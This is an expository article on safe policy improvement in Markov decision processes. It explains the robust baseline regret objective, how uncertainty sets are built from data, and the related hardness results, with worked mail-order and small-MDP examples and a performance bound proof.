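# Minimizing robust regret against a baseline policy: the objective, its computational hardness and the approximate algorithm

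## Improving on a policy already in use with an imperfect model

Safe policy improvement is the problem of finding a decision rule that an organisation can know, before using it, will do at least as well as its current one. The organisation has a limited record of its past decisions and a somewhat inaccurate model of the system built from that record. The problem arises in marketing, inventory control, medicine and finance, where managers seldom try an untested rule on customers or patients without some guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) proposes choosing the rule with the largest worst-case gain over the current one across all models consistent with the data. The proposal builds on the theory of robust Markov decision processes, an active field since the mid-2000s.

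### A firm that wants to write to its customers more often

A hypothetical mail-order firm has customers who are either active or lapsed in any given month. The firm has always sent its active customers one mailing a month (light contact). Someone now suggests four mailings a month (heavy contact), which would bring in more orders immediately but drive some customers away. Lapsed customers get a standing offer, and some of them come back. The firm's records cover many thousands of months of light contact, plus a trial of heavy contact with four customers, two of whom were still active a month later.

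| State | Action | Profit that month | Estimated chance of being active next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | light contact | 6 | 0.75 |
| active | heavy contact | 9 | 0.50 |
| lapsed | standing offer | 0 | 0.25 |

The firm counts profit that arrives a month later at 0.8 of its face value. With these figures, an active customer is worth 20 under light contact and 22.5 under heavy contact (the arithmetic comes below), so heavy contact is the best policy for the estimated model. But if the true chance of staying active after heavy contact is 0.25 rather than the estimated 0.50, heavy contact is worth only 18, and the firm earns a tenth less than it would under light contact.

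Heavy contact beats light contact only if more than 37.5% of customers stay, so the firm will switch whenever two or more of its four trial customers stay. If each customer's true chance of staying is 0.25, this happens about 26% of the time. Every such switch rests on an overestimate, because a correct or low estimate would have left light contact in place. Maximising over a noisy model favours the actions whose returns the noise has inflated. The problem is worse when the records come from the old policy, because they are thinnest where a new policy would depart from it.

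Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and variance approximation in value function estimates*, derived approximate formulas for the bias and variance that come from estimating a policy's value with estimated transition probabilities instead of the true ones. They tested the formulas on the transaction and mailing histories of a real catalogue firm. In a simulated customer-interaction problem, Petrik and colleagues found that the policy optimal for the estimated model could do far worse than the policy it was meant to replace, especially with few samples.

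### The Markov decision process

The firm's problem is a small Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, a distribution p₀ over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the example, γ is 0.8 and every customer starts active.

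A stationary policy π selects an action based only on the current state. It can be deterministic, with one fixed action per state, or randomized, with a fixed probability for each action in each state. For example, tossing a coin every month to choose between light and heavy contact is a randomized policy, with a value of about 21.4 under the estimated model.

The return ρ(π, ξ) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the policy is π and the transition probabilities are ξ:

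ρ(π, ξ) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The value function v(s) is the same quantity for a process that starts in state s, so the return is the average of v over p₀. For light contact it satisfies two linear equations:

v(active) = 6 + 0.8 × [0.75 v(active) + 0.25 v(lapsed)]

v(lapsed) = 0 + 0.8 × [0.25 v(active) + 0.75 v(lapsed)]

According to the second equation, a lapsed customer is worth half as much as an active one. Substituting this into the first gives v(active) = 20. Under heavy contact, 6 becomes 9 and 0.75 becomes the relevant chance of staying, so v(active) is 22.5 if that chance is 0.50 and 18 if it is 0.25.

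State occupancy is the discounted share of time that the process spends in each state:

u(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

Under light contact, a customer is active for two thirds of this discounted time. The return is the occupancy-weighted average reward divided by 1 − γ, which is (2/3 × 6) / 0.2 = 20. Under heavy contact, the active share is 0.5 in the estimated model but 0.4 in the true one. This explains the missing profit, since the firm earns more per active month than under light contact but has fewer active months.

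When the transition probabilities are known, an MDP is easy to solve, and some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal. However, the return is in general neither linear nor convex in those probabilities, because it can contain products of probabilities from different states, as in a five-state example in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026). Good performance under the estimated probabilities is therefore weak evidence of good performance under slightly different ones.

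### Safety and the set of plausible models

The policy now in use is the baseline policy, π_B; in the example it is light contact. A policy π is safe if its return under the true transition probabilities P* is at least that of the baseline:

ρ(π, P*) ≥ ρ(π_B, P*)

Heavy contact fails this test, 18 against 20. The firm can't run the test, because it doesn't know P*. It has the nominal model P̂ (the estimates in the table) and an error function e(s, a), which bounds the L1 distance between the estimated and true transition probabilities for each state-action pair. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. The bound can come from sample counts, using a statistical inequality, or from domain knowledge. Four trial customers alone would justify only a very loose bound, so suppose the firm has seen similar campaigns elsewhere and can set e(active, heavy) = 0.5.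 The chance of staying active may then be off by up to 0.25 in either direction (the chance of lapsing shifts by the same amount, for a total of 0.5), which leaves a range from 0.25 to 0.75.

The uncertainty set Ξ contains every model that respects the bounds:

Ξ = { ξ : ‖ξ(· | s, a) − P̂(· | s, a)‖₁ ≤ e(s, a) for every s and a }

The literature describes an imaginary opponent, nature, who sees the policy and then picks the most harmful model ξ from Ξ. If the error function is right, the true model P* is in Ξ, so whatever holds against nature's worst pick also holds in reality. If the other two rows of the table are exact, heavy contact returns between 18 and 30, depending on the model, and the firm has no guarantee because 18 is below 20.

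### What rectangularity permits and forbids

Suppose the standing offer is uncertain too, with an error bound of 0.5. The chance p that an active customer stays under heavy contact is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the chance q that a lapsed customer returns is between 0 and 0.5. The permitted pairs (p, q) form a rectangle. Nature may combine any p with any q, including the corner p = 0.25, q = 0, where customers leave quickly and never come back. Such an uncertainty set is called (s,a)-rectangular because nature's choice for one state-action pair does not restrict its choice for any other. The set Ξ above always has this property, because it constrains each state-action pair separately.

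Rectangularity forbids any link between the pairs. The firm might know, for example, that customers who drift away easily also drift back easily, so that p + q = 0.75. The permitted models then lie on a diagonal of the rectangle, which excludes the bad corner. The return of heavy contact is exactly 22.5 for every model on that diagonal, because customers leaving faster is offset by their coming back faster, whereas at the bad corner it is 11.25. A firm that adopts the rectangular set makes the computation easier, but it ignores the link and gets a more pessimistic answer.

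Under a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, transition probabilities vary independently across states but may be linked across actions within a state. In Grand-Clément's example, the transitions out of two states depend on the numbers p and p′, respectively. The set is s-rectangular if p and p′ can vary freely, but not if they must be equal, because fixing the transitions out of one state then fixes them for the other.

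### Solving the robust problem one state at a time

A robust MDP judges each policy by its return under the worst model in the uncertainty set and looks for the policy that maximises this worst case. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the best worst-case values satisfy

v(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ × min Σ ξ(s′ | s, a) v(s′) }

where the minimum runs over the transition probabilities that the set allows for that one pair. This is the ordinary equation for an optimal policy with a small minimisation inside it.

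Dynamic programming solves the equation by starting from a guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. In the example, starting from zero, an active customer is worth 9 after one round, and heavy contact looks best because only the current month counts. In the second round, the worst-case probabilities are p = 0.25 for heavy contact and q = 0 for the offer. Heavy contact gives 9 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 9 = 10.8 and light contact gives 6 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 9 = 11.4, so light contact becomes the best choice. The third round gives 12.84, and the values keep rising towards 15, the worst-case return of light contact. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

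Rectangularity matters for the inner minimum because it ensures that nature's separate choices for each state-action pair together form a model in the set. For a fixed policy, finding the worst case is therefore itself an MDP, whose "actions" are the permitted transition probabilities. If p and q must satisfy p + q = 0.75, the separate choices p = 0.25 and q = 0 no longer form a permitted model. Dynamic programming still returns 11.25 for heavy contact, but this is only a lower bound on the true worst case of 22.5.

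### Polynomial time and hardness

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, which is the usual theoretical standard for "efficient". NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula, where the assignment itself is the proof. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. coNP is the class in which every "no" has a short proof, and a coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as establishing that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Both kinds of question arise in comparing policies, because a single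 model can show that a new policy falls short of the old one, but showing that it never does requires ruling out every model in the set. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves coNP-hardness for a question of the second kind, using a construction in which a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the gap between two policies' returns stays below a threshold across the whole set. Hardness concerns the worst inputs as they grow, so there may still be fast solutions to particular instances or restricted classes, slow exact methods for small problems, and often good approximations. Some problems are hard even to approximate, but that takes a separate proof.

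For uncertainty sets without any structure, even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a graph with n vertices contains a tour that visits each vertex once and returns to its start. Turn the vertices into states with a single action each, pay a reward of 1 at the starting vertex and 0 elsewhere, and let nature choose any transition matrix that follows the graph's edges and whose rows and columns all sum to one. Nature minimizes the return by staying away from the start for as long as possible, and it can push the return down to 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when the tour exists. The hardness comes from the condition on the columns, which ties together the transitions out of all the states. Rectangularity rules out such a condition, and *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust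 MDPs* (2026) shows that one can then compute a near-optimal robust policy in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, in 1/(1 − γ), in the logarithm of the required precision and in the length of the set's description.

Petrik and colleagues make assumptions under which an ordinary robust MDP would be tractable. They assume that the rewards are known (they consider the extension to estimated rewards straightforward), only the transition probabilities are uncertain, the uncertainty set is the (s,a)-rectangular set Ξ built from L1 bounds, and the baseline policy is deterministic. But their problem involves two policies, and nature must choose one model for both. In the firm's case, light and heavy contact send lapsed customers the same offer, so a low q lowers both returns, and nature can no longer find the most harmful model from one policy's values alone. Petrik and colleagues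 point out that rectangularity alone does not make this problem tractable.

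## Building the set of plausible models from data

In the mail-order example, the nominal model P̂ and the error function e(s, a) were given. In practice, an analyst has to compute both from records. A tighter set of plausible models lets the analyst guarantee more improvement over the baseline policy.

### From counts to an error bound

Each record is a transition: a customer's state, the action that the firm took, and the customer's state a month later. For every state-action pair, the analyst counts the records that start there, N(s, a), and how many of those end in each next state, N(s, a, s′). Their ratio is the nominal model:

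P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

Petrik and colleagues compute the error bound from the counts as well:

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) × log( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, log is the natural logarithm, and δ is the risk of error the analyst will tolerate. P̂ and e(s, a) together determine the uncertainty set Ξ.

With 5 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, e is about 0.42 after 100 records of a state-action pair and 0.13 after 1,000. The largest possible L1 distance is 2, between two distributions that have no next state in common. Halving e takes four times as much data, while increasing confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 takes only 18% more for the same e.

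The mail-order firm has two states and three state-action pairs (so 3 replaces |S||A| in the formula). Its four trial customers give e = 1.66 for heavy contact. No distribution is further than 1 from the estimated 50–50 split, so this bound excludes nothing. The firm would need 44 trial customers to reduce e to 0.5, the value it borrowed from earlier campaigns. To guarantee that heavy contact beats light contact, it would need 176 trial customers, half of whom stayed, even if the other two rows of the table were exact.

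### Deriving the bound

The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one group of next states. There are 2^|S| such groups, and two of them (the empty group and the group of all states) never show a gap. For any other group, each record either lands in it or doesn't, like the toss of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability, then gives a chance of at most exp(−Nε²/2) that the frequency is too high by ε/2 or more. Adding up these chances over all the groups gives an inequality that Weissman and coauthors published in 2003:

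Pr( ‖P*(· | s, a) − P̂(· | s, a)‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^|S| − 2) × exp( −N(s, a) ε² / 2 )

The sum is a union bound, since the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their chances. Petrik and colleagues drop the −2, set the right-hand side equal to δ/(|S||A|) and solve for ε, which gives the formula for e(s, a). A second union bound, over the |S||A| pairs, limits the total risk to δ.

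### What the confidence level covers

If the analyst repeatedly collected fresh records and built a new set each time, at most a fraction δ of the sets would miss the true model P*. When a set contains P*, the guarantee holds for every policy at once, so the analyst can compare thousands of policies on the same data and keep the best one without weakening the guarantee.

The proof assumes N(s, a) independent draws from each state-action pair. In records from a running business, the counts depend on the outcomes. For example, a firm that ends a trial as soon as the results look good gets a biased estimate. One way to handle this dependence is a further union bound over the possible counts, which adds a modest logarithmic term.

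A worse problem arises when a deterministic baseline generated all the records. Every other action then has a count of zero, and the set allows it any outcome whatsoever. The analyst needs trials or outside knowledge to say anything about those actions. (For their grid experiments, Petrik and colleagues collected the data with a uniformly random policy.)

### The cost of additional states

The 2^|S| inside the logarithm contributes about 0.69 per state, so the number of records needed per pair grows roughly linearly with the number of states. The number of pairs grows too, so the whole data set has to grow about quadratically, as Petrik and Russell (2019) point out in *Beyond Confidence Regions*. The table gives the records needed per pair for e = 0.1, with two actions and δ = 0.05.

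| States | Any state may follow | At most four known states may follow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,753 | 1,615 |
| 50 | 8,452 | 2,075 |
| 500 | 71,296 | 2,536 |

Even when e is small, the estimated return can be inaccurate, because errors in the transitions accumulate over time. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) quotes an earlier formula for how many records of each pair are enough to keep the loss against the baseline below a chosen tolerance. For a grid with 25 states and four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value, the formula gives about 8.2 million records per pair. Collecting this much data is often impractical, so users commonly pick a minimum count by hand. They can still compute the theoretical bound on the loss at that count, but the bound may be enormous.

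### Ruling out next states

The right-hand column of the table shows the easiest improvement. If only four states can follow a given action, 2⁴ replaces 2^|S|, and the remaining dependence on the number of states is logarithmic. For example, a firm whose customers can move up or down by only one loyalty tier a month knows which states can follow without any data.

Inferring the list of possible next states from the data is riskier. In one of their comparisons, Petrik and Russell use the heuristic of treating any transition missing from the records as impossible. A transition with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 records, and a set that forbids it excludes the true model no matter how large e is. If that transition is a rare disaster, the set leaves out an event that a robust method should guard against.

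By replacing each transition with a chain of two-way choices, Wienhöft and colleagues get most of the saving without knowing the next states in advance. Suppose an action leads to three states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the rewritten model, it leads to the first state or an auxiliary state, with probability 0.5 each, and the auxiliary state leads to the second with probability 0.6 or the third with probability 0.4. The auxiliary step has no reward or discounting, so every policy keeps its return. The rewritten model has more state-action pairs to bound, but the required count grows only logarithmically with their number, and each pair has just two next states. For 500 states and four actions, the logarithmic factor in the required count falls from about 358 to about 20. The transformation is used only in the proof, and the algorithm runs on the original data.

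Two-way choices also allow tighter intervals, because an analyst can compute the interval for a coin toss from the beta distribution instead of relying on a general inequality. Further improvement is probably possible. Researchers in a neighbouring field, statistical model checking, also estimate MDPs from samples, in order to verify how a system behaves. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes that field's statistical methods as "quite naive".

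### Bayesian credible sets

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution over transition probabilities and updates it with the records. For each state-action pair, Petrik and Russell centre the set on the mean of the updated distribution and choose the smallest radius that leaves less than δ/(|S||A|) of the probability outside the set. There is no formula for this radius, so they draw 1,000 samples per pair from the updated distribution, sort them by distance from the mean, and estimate the radius from the sorted distances.

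For the mail-order firm, a prior that treats every chance of staying as equally likely gives a radius of about 0.80 after the four trial customers. The chance of staying is then between 0.10 and 0.90, a range still too wide to approve heavy contact, though it excludes the extreme values. A prior built from similar campaigns would narrow the range further. With a prior, δ becomes the probability, given these particular records and that prior, that the true model lies outside the set. If the prior is bad, an analyst can be confident in a set that excludes the true model.

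Petrik and Russell also propose RSVF, which doesn't require the set to contain the true model. In an ordinary robust MDP, only the selected policy's return needs a lower bound, so the set has to be pessimistic enough only for that policy's value function. RSVF alternates between solving the robust MDP and enlarging the set until this holds. The resulting sets are smaller, but they can't be used directly for safe policy improvement against a baseline. The guaranteed improvement is a difference between two returns under the same model, and a set fitted to one policy's value function doesn't guarantee a bound on that difference. Credible sets can be used for this purpose because they contain the true model with the stated probability.

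In simulations with a known true model, Petrik and Russell counted how often the computed lower bound on the return exceeded the true return. In the simplest test, a single transition to one of five states at 95% confidence, this never happened with the 2016 bound or with credible sets. It happened about 5% of the time with RSVF, as intended. On two small MDPs, it never happened even with RSVF. The sets therefore seem much larger than they need to be, at least for bounding one policy's return. However, in the single-transition tests the true model came from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so those results don't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

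### Pooling records that share a probability

Analysts often know something about how a system works even when they don't know its probabilities. In the battery problem of Petrik and colleagues, for instance, they know the physics of charging, and only the price movements are uncertain. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses a different kind of knowledge, that several state-action pairs share the same unknown probabilities.

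Their Gridworld benchmark has 25 cells and four directions of movement. The player moves in the chosen direction with probability p and in each of the other three with probability (1 − p)/3. The analyst doesn't know p but knows it is the same everywhere. Engelen and colleagues label every transition with its formula in the unknown parameters, then add up the counts of all state-action pairs with the same labels. If 100 pairs share p, five records of each pair give 500 records of p, and the error bound for each pair shrinks by a factor of ten.

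They add this pooling to SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), which Laroche and colleagues introduced in 2019. SPIBB keeps the baseline's action probabilities for any pair with too few records and optimises the rest under the nominal model. With pooled counts, more pairs have enough records to be optimised.

A second technique removes actions before looking at any data. For each state, Engelen and colleagues compute the value the decision maker can secure even if every random outcome is the worst possible. They delete any action that can't reach that value even if every outcome is the best possible, because no optimal policy takes it. They also tried a more exact version that passes the equations to an automated theorem solver. One solver needed six hours to establish that a single state-action pair in Gridworld could not be removed, and another had no answer after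 twelve.

Engelen and colleagues compared the methods on five benchmarks with 25 to 1,321 states, repeating each experiment with 1,024 random seeds. In Gridworld and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 relative to standard SPIBB. Removing actions reduced it by a factor of about 100 in the two benchmarks where it had any effect. Taxi was the only benchmark that allowed both techniques, and combining them worked best there.

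The averages do not show the worst runs, which fell below the baseline in three benchmarks. They fell further with pooling than without it, because a wrong pooled estimate affects many state-action pairs at once. Engelen and colleagues observe that all the losses stayed within the margin that the theory allows. But for rock-paper-scissors with a threshold of 200 records, that margin is about 41 points, which is more than the 40 points between the best and worst possible results of a 20-round game. Raising the threshold to 1,000 reduces the margin to about 19 points and makes the bad runs less severe. The measured savings are therefore in average simulated performance, and the formal guarantee at these sample sizes is weak or empty.

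Pooling counts can also narrow the bounds of Ξ while keeping it rectangular. Requiring a single value of p throughout would shrink the set further, but it would no longer be rectangular.

### When the true model lies outside the set

If the true model is not in Ξ, the computed guarantee may be false. Suppose the firm trusts its earlier campaigns too much and sets e = 0.2 for heavy contact, which puts the chance of staying between 0.4 and 0.6. Heavy contact then returns at least 20.45, against 20 for light contact, and the firm switches. If the true chance is 0.25, it earns 18. Nothing in the calculation gives a warning. (A miss in the other direction, with a true chance of 0.8, would have been harmless.)

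Sampling error makes the set miss the true model with probability at most δ. That limit doesn't cover mistaken assumptions, and collecting more data makes their effect worse. If the firm tries heavy contact only on its most loyal customers, half of them may stay when only a quarter of all customers would. The estimate is then off by an L1 distance of 0.5. With fewer than 44 trial customers, the bound is wide enough to cover an error of that size, but beyond that the set shrinks around the wrong estimate. The assumptions can also fail because customers' habits change after the firm collects its records, or because the analyst pools pairs that differ.

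The analyst can detect some of these errors by splitting the records by date and estimating a model from each half, with its own error bounds. If one true model lies within both sets of bounds, the two estimates for any pair differ by no more than the sum of their bounds. With 4,000 months of light contact in each half, a gap of more than about five percentage points between the two estimates of the chance of staying would signal a problem. The analyst can use the same comparison to check two pairs before pooling them. The firm also knows what light contact has earned. If that figure is clearly outside the range of returns that Ξ allows for the baseline, something in the model is wrong.

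These checks are weakest for the actions that a new policy would introduce, since those have the fewest records. To check those actions, the firm needs a new trial on randomly chosen customers. If 40 customers receive heavy contact and only 10 stay, the assumed range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the chance of staying is doubtful, because a true chance of 0.4 or more would produce 10 or fewer stayers at most 3.5% of the time.

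## The objective: comparing both policies under the same model

Given a set of plausible models, the analyst can look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the baseline. Petrik and colleagues compare the two policies under the same model because the firm will face the same customers whichever policy it runs.

### The robust policy improvement problem

The task is to find the largest number ζ for which some policy π satisfies

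ρ(π, ξ) ≥ ρ(π_B, ξ) + ζ for every ξ in Ξ

This is the same as solving

max_π min_ξ [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ]

where π ranges over all stationary policies, including randomized ones, and ξ ranges over Ξ. Nature sees the proposed policy and picks the model under which it compares worst with the baseline. The inner minimum is the policy's guaranteed improvement. With its sign reversed, it is the robust baseline regret, which is the most the firm could lose by switching.

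In the mail-order example, if the chance of staying under heavy contact ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, heavy contact returns between 18 and 30, and light contact returns 20. The guaranteed improvement is therefore −2 for heavy contact and 0 for light contact. Choosing between them by coin toss each month returns 18.75 in the worst case, a guaranteed improvement of −1.25. No other mixture beats light contact either, so the solution is to keep light contact. With a narrower range of 0.4 to 0.6, the solution would be heavy contact, with a guaranteed improvement of ζ = 0.45.

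### Why an exact solution is safe

Let π_S be a policy that solves the problem, and suppose that the true model P* is in Ξ.

1. The baseline is one of the candidates and its difference from itself is always 0, so the maximum is at least 0.
2. π_S attains the maximum, so ρ(π_S, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ≥ 0 for every ξ in Ξ.
3. P* is one of those models, so ρ(π_S, P*) ≥ ρ(π_B, P*).

The same argument shows that the true improvement is at least ζ. It also covers policies that are not optimal, since any policy with a guaranteed improvement of 0 or more is safe. An analyst who can't find the best policy can therefore still use a worse one, provided they can establish the minimum over ξ for it. (That minimum turns out to be hard to compute.)

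If the uncertainty set comes from samples, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It covers only expected return, so a safe policy can still lose money on a particular customer or in a particular year.

### When the guaranteed improvement is zero

If the baseline is optimal under at least one model in Ξ, no policy has a positive guaranteed improvement, because no policy can outperform the baseline under that model. The mail-order firm therefore gets no positive guarantee until its data rule out every model in which fewer than 37.5% of customers stay after heavy contact.

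*Adaptive Policy Portfolios* gives a starker example. An engineer has to calibrate an actuator, a device that turns a control signal into movement, without knowing its slip level p, which is between 0 and 1. The available calibrations c run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8, and the chance of success is 1 − (p − c)². If the current setting is 1/8, the slip level might also be exactly 1/8, and then any change would make success less likely. The same is true of every other setting, so the engineer always keeps the current one.

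Even if a baseline is suboptimal under every model, there may be no policy that is guaranteed to improve on it. Suppose that one new policy gains 1 under model ξ₁ and loses 5 under ξ₂, while another loses 5 under ξ₁ and gains 1 under ξ₂. One of the two beats the baseline under each model, but an even mixture of them loses 2 under both models, and any other mixture loses more than 2 under one of them.

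The objective also depends only on the worst difference. Suppose the firm knows that exactly half its customers stay after heavy contact, but the chance q that a lapsed customer comes back could be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

| Chance that a lapsed customer returns | Light contact | Heavy contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 27 |

Heavy contact is never worse than light contact and nearly always better, but its guaranteed improvement is 0, the same as the baseline's. Both policies and every mixture of them therefore solve the problem. A sensible way to break the tie is to use the nominal model, under which heavy contact earns 2.5 more. This doesn't reduce safety, because all the tied policies are safe.

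### The usual test uses separate bounds

A more common way to decide whether to switch is to make a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's return and an optimistic estimate of the baseline's, and to switch only if

min_ξ ρ(π, ξ) ≥ max_ξ ρ(π_B, ξ)

Petrik and colleagues describe this as the standard approach and cite Thomas and coauthors (2015), who build such bounds from data without a model of the system. Any policy that passes the test is safe, because its true return is at least the left-hand side and the baseline's true return is at most the right-hand side.

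The two sides of the test can use different models, even though at most one model can be true. In the last table, light contact returns 15 if lapsed customers never come back and 22.5 if half of them come back each month. If light contact is on both sides of the test, it fails because 15 is less than 22.5. The baseline can pass this test against itself only if its return is the same under every model.

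Petrik and colleagues give a two-state example in which the test excludes a policy that is plainly better. The process starts in state x₀, where two actions both lead to state x₁ for certain. The baseline's action has a reward of 0, and the other has a reward of 1. The only action in x₁ has an uncertain outcome, with a reward of 10/γ under one model and −10/γ under another. This reward arrives one step later, so it is worth 10 or −10 at the start.

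| | Favourable model | Unfavourable model |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

Under a model in between, where the good outcome has probability λ, the new policy returns 20λ − 9 and the baseline returns 20λ − 10. The new policy is therefore better by 1 whichever model is true, and maximising the guaranteed improvement selects it. The separate-bounds test compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best return, 10, so the new policy fails by 19.

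If the new action pays d instead of 1 and the uncertain payment is c or −c, the test compares d − c with c, so the new policy passes only if d is at least 2c. However large d is, the firm will forgo the gain if the payment in x₁ is uncertain enough, even though that uncertainty doesn't affect which action is better in x₀.

An algorithm based on the test first solves the ordinary robust MDP. It then adopts the resulting policy if its worst return exceeds the baseline's best return, and otherwise keeps the baseline. In the two-state example, solving the robust MDP yields the better policy, whose worst-case return is −9, compared with −10 for the baseline. The algorithm still rejects this policy because −9 does not exceed the baseline's best return.

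For any policy, the two approaches are related by

min_ξ [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ] ≥ min_ξ ρ(π, ξ) − max_ξ ρ(π_B, ξ)

so a policy that passes the test always has a guaranteed improvement of at least 0. The two sides are equal when the policies have no uncertain state-action pair in common. With a rectangular set, nature can then choose the worst transitions for the new policy and the best ones for the baseline within a single model. The test is too cautious only because of shared uncertain choices, such as the action in x₁.

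### A case in which only a randomized policy helps

Ordinary robust MDPs with (s,a)-rectangular sets always have a deterministic optimal policy. This need not hold when policies are compared against a baseline, as Petrik and colleagues show with another small example. The process starts in state x₁, where action a₂ ends it with a reward of 2. Action a₁ has an uncertain outcome. Under model ξ₂ it ends the process with a reward of 1, and under ξ₁ it leads to another state, x₁₁, where the decision maker can choose a reward of 2 or 3. The baseline chooses a₁ and, at x₁₁, the reward of 2. There is no discounting. A new policy should choose the reward of 3 at x₁₁, so the only decision left is between a₁ and a₂.

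| Policy | Return under ξ₁ | Return under ξ₂ | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| a₁, then take the 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| a₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Even mixture of a₁ and a₂ | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

For each deterministic policy, nature can choose a model that reduces the gain to 0. A policy that chooses a₁ with probability x gains x under ξ₁ and 1 − x under ξ₂. Its guaranteed improvement is the smaller of the two, which is largest at x = 1/2. Nature knows x when it picks the model, but it must pick before the action is drawn. The result also holds for models between ξ₁ and ξ₂, because the return is linear in the single uncertain probability.

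Mixing is worthwhile here only because of the baseline. Without it, a₂ is the robust choice, since it returns 2 under both models while the mixture might return only 1.5. But when a₁ does badly, so does the baseline, and the mixture still beats it by 0.5. A policy with the best guaranteed improvement can therefore have a lower worst-case return than the policy that solves the ordinary robust MDP.

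Restricting a decision maker to deterministic policies can reduce the best guarantee by an arbitrarily large factor. In this example the best deterministic guarantee is 0 and the best randomized one is 1/2, so no multiple of the first reaches the second. The ratio can also be arbitrarily large when the deterministic guarantee is positive. Suppose the process begins with an extra step in which a sure reward of 0.01 is available but the baseline misses it. The best deterministic guarantee becomes 0.01 and the best randomized guarantee 0.51, which is 51 times as much, and shrinking the extra reward makes the ratio as large as one likes.

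A firm with thousands of customers can easily carry out a randomized policy by sending different mailings to randomly chosen customers. A hospital may be unable to assign treatments at random, and would then have to accept the smaller guarantee.

### How far the solution can be from the best policy

Safety only compares the new policy with the old one. Let π* be the best policy for the true model, and let the performance loss of a policy be the amount by which it falls short of π*:

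Φ(π) = ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π, P*)

Petrik and colleagues prove that, if P* is in Ξ, any solution π_S satisfies

Φ(π_S) ≤ min { 2γR_max / (1 − γ)² × [ E(π*) + E(π_B) ], Φ(π_B) }

R_max is the largest absolute value of any reward. E(π) is the average error bound over the state-action pairs that π uses, weighted by how much time π spends in each state under the true model:

E(π) = Σ u(s) × e(s, π(s))

The proof starts with a single policy and finds how much its return can differ between P* and another model ξ in the set. Let v* and v′ be its value functions under the two models, and read P* and ξ as the matrices of its transition probabilities. The rewards cancel when one value equation is subtracted from the other, leaving

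v* − v′ = γ(P* − ξ)v′ + γP*(v* − v′)

The difference in value is an error from the current step plus the discounted difference from the next state onwards. Unrolling the equation turns the total difference into a discounted sum of one-step errors along the path that the policy follows under P*. Both P* and ξ are within e(s, a) of the nominal model, so they are at most 2e(s, a) apart, and no value is larger in size than R_max/(1 − γ). Each one-step error is therefore at most 2γR_max/(1 − γ) × e(s, π(s)). The discounted weight on each state is u(s)/(1 − γ), so

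| ρ(π, P*) − ρ(π, ξ) | ≤ 2γR_max / (1 − γ)² × E(π)

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the size of the values, and the other from adding up errors over time.

The rest of the proof brings in the baseline:

Φ(π_S) = ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*) − [ ρ(π_S, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*) ]

≤ ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*) − min_ξ [ ρ(π_S, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ]

≤ ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*) − min_ξ [ ρ(π*, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ]

≤ [ ρ(π*, P*) − min_ξ ρ(π*, ξ) ] + [ max_ξ ρ(π_B, ξ) − ρ(π_B, P*) ]

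The first line adds and subtracts the baseline's return. The next step replaces the true improvement with the worst one in the set. π* can then replace π_S because no policy has a larger guaranteed improvement than π_S. The last step uses separate models for π* and the baseline. Each bracket is then the change in one policy's return between P* and another model, so the inequality for a single policy bounds both brackets and gives the error term in the theorem. The alternative bound, Φ(π_B), is the safety result written in terms of loss.

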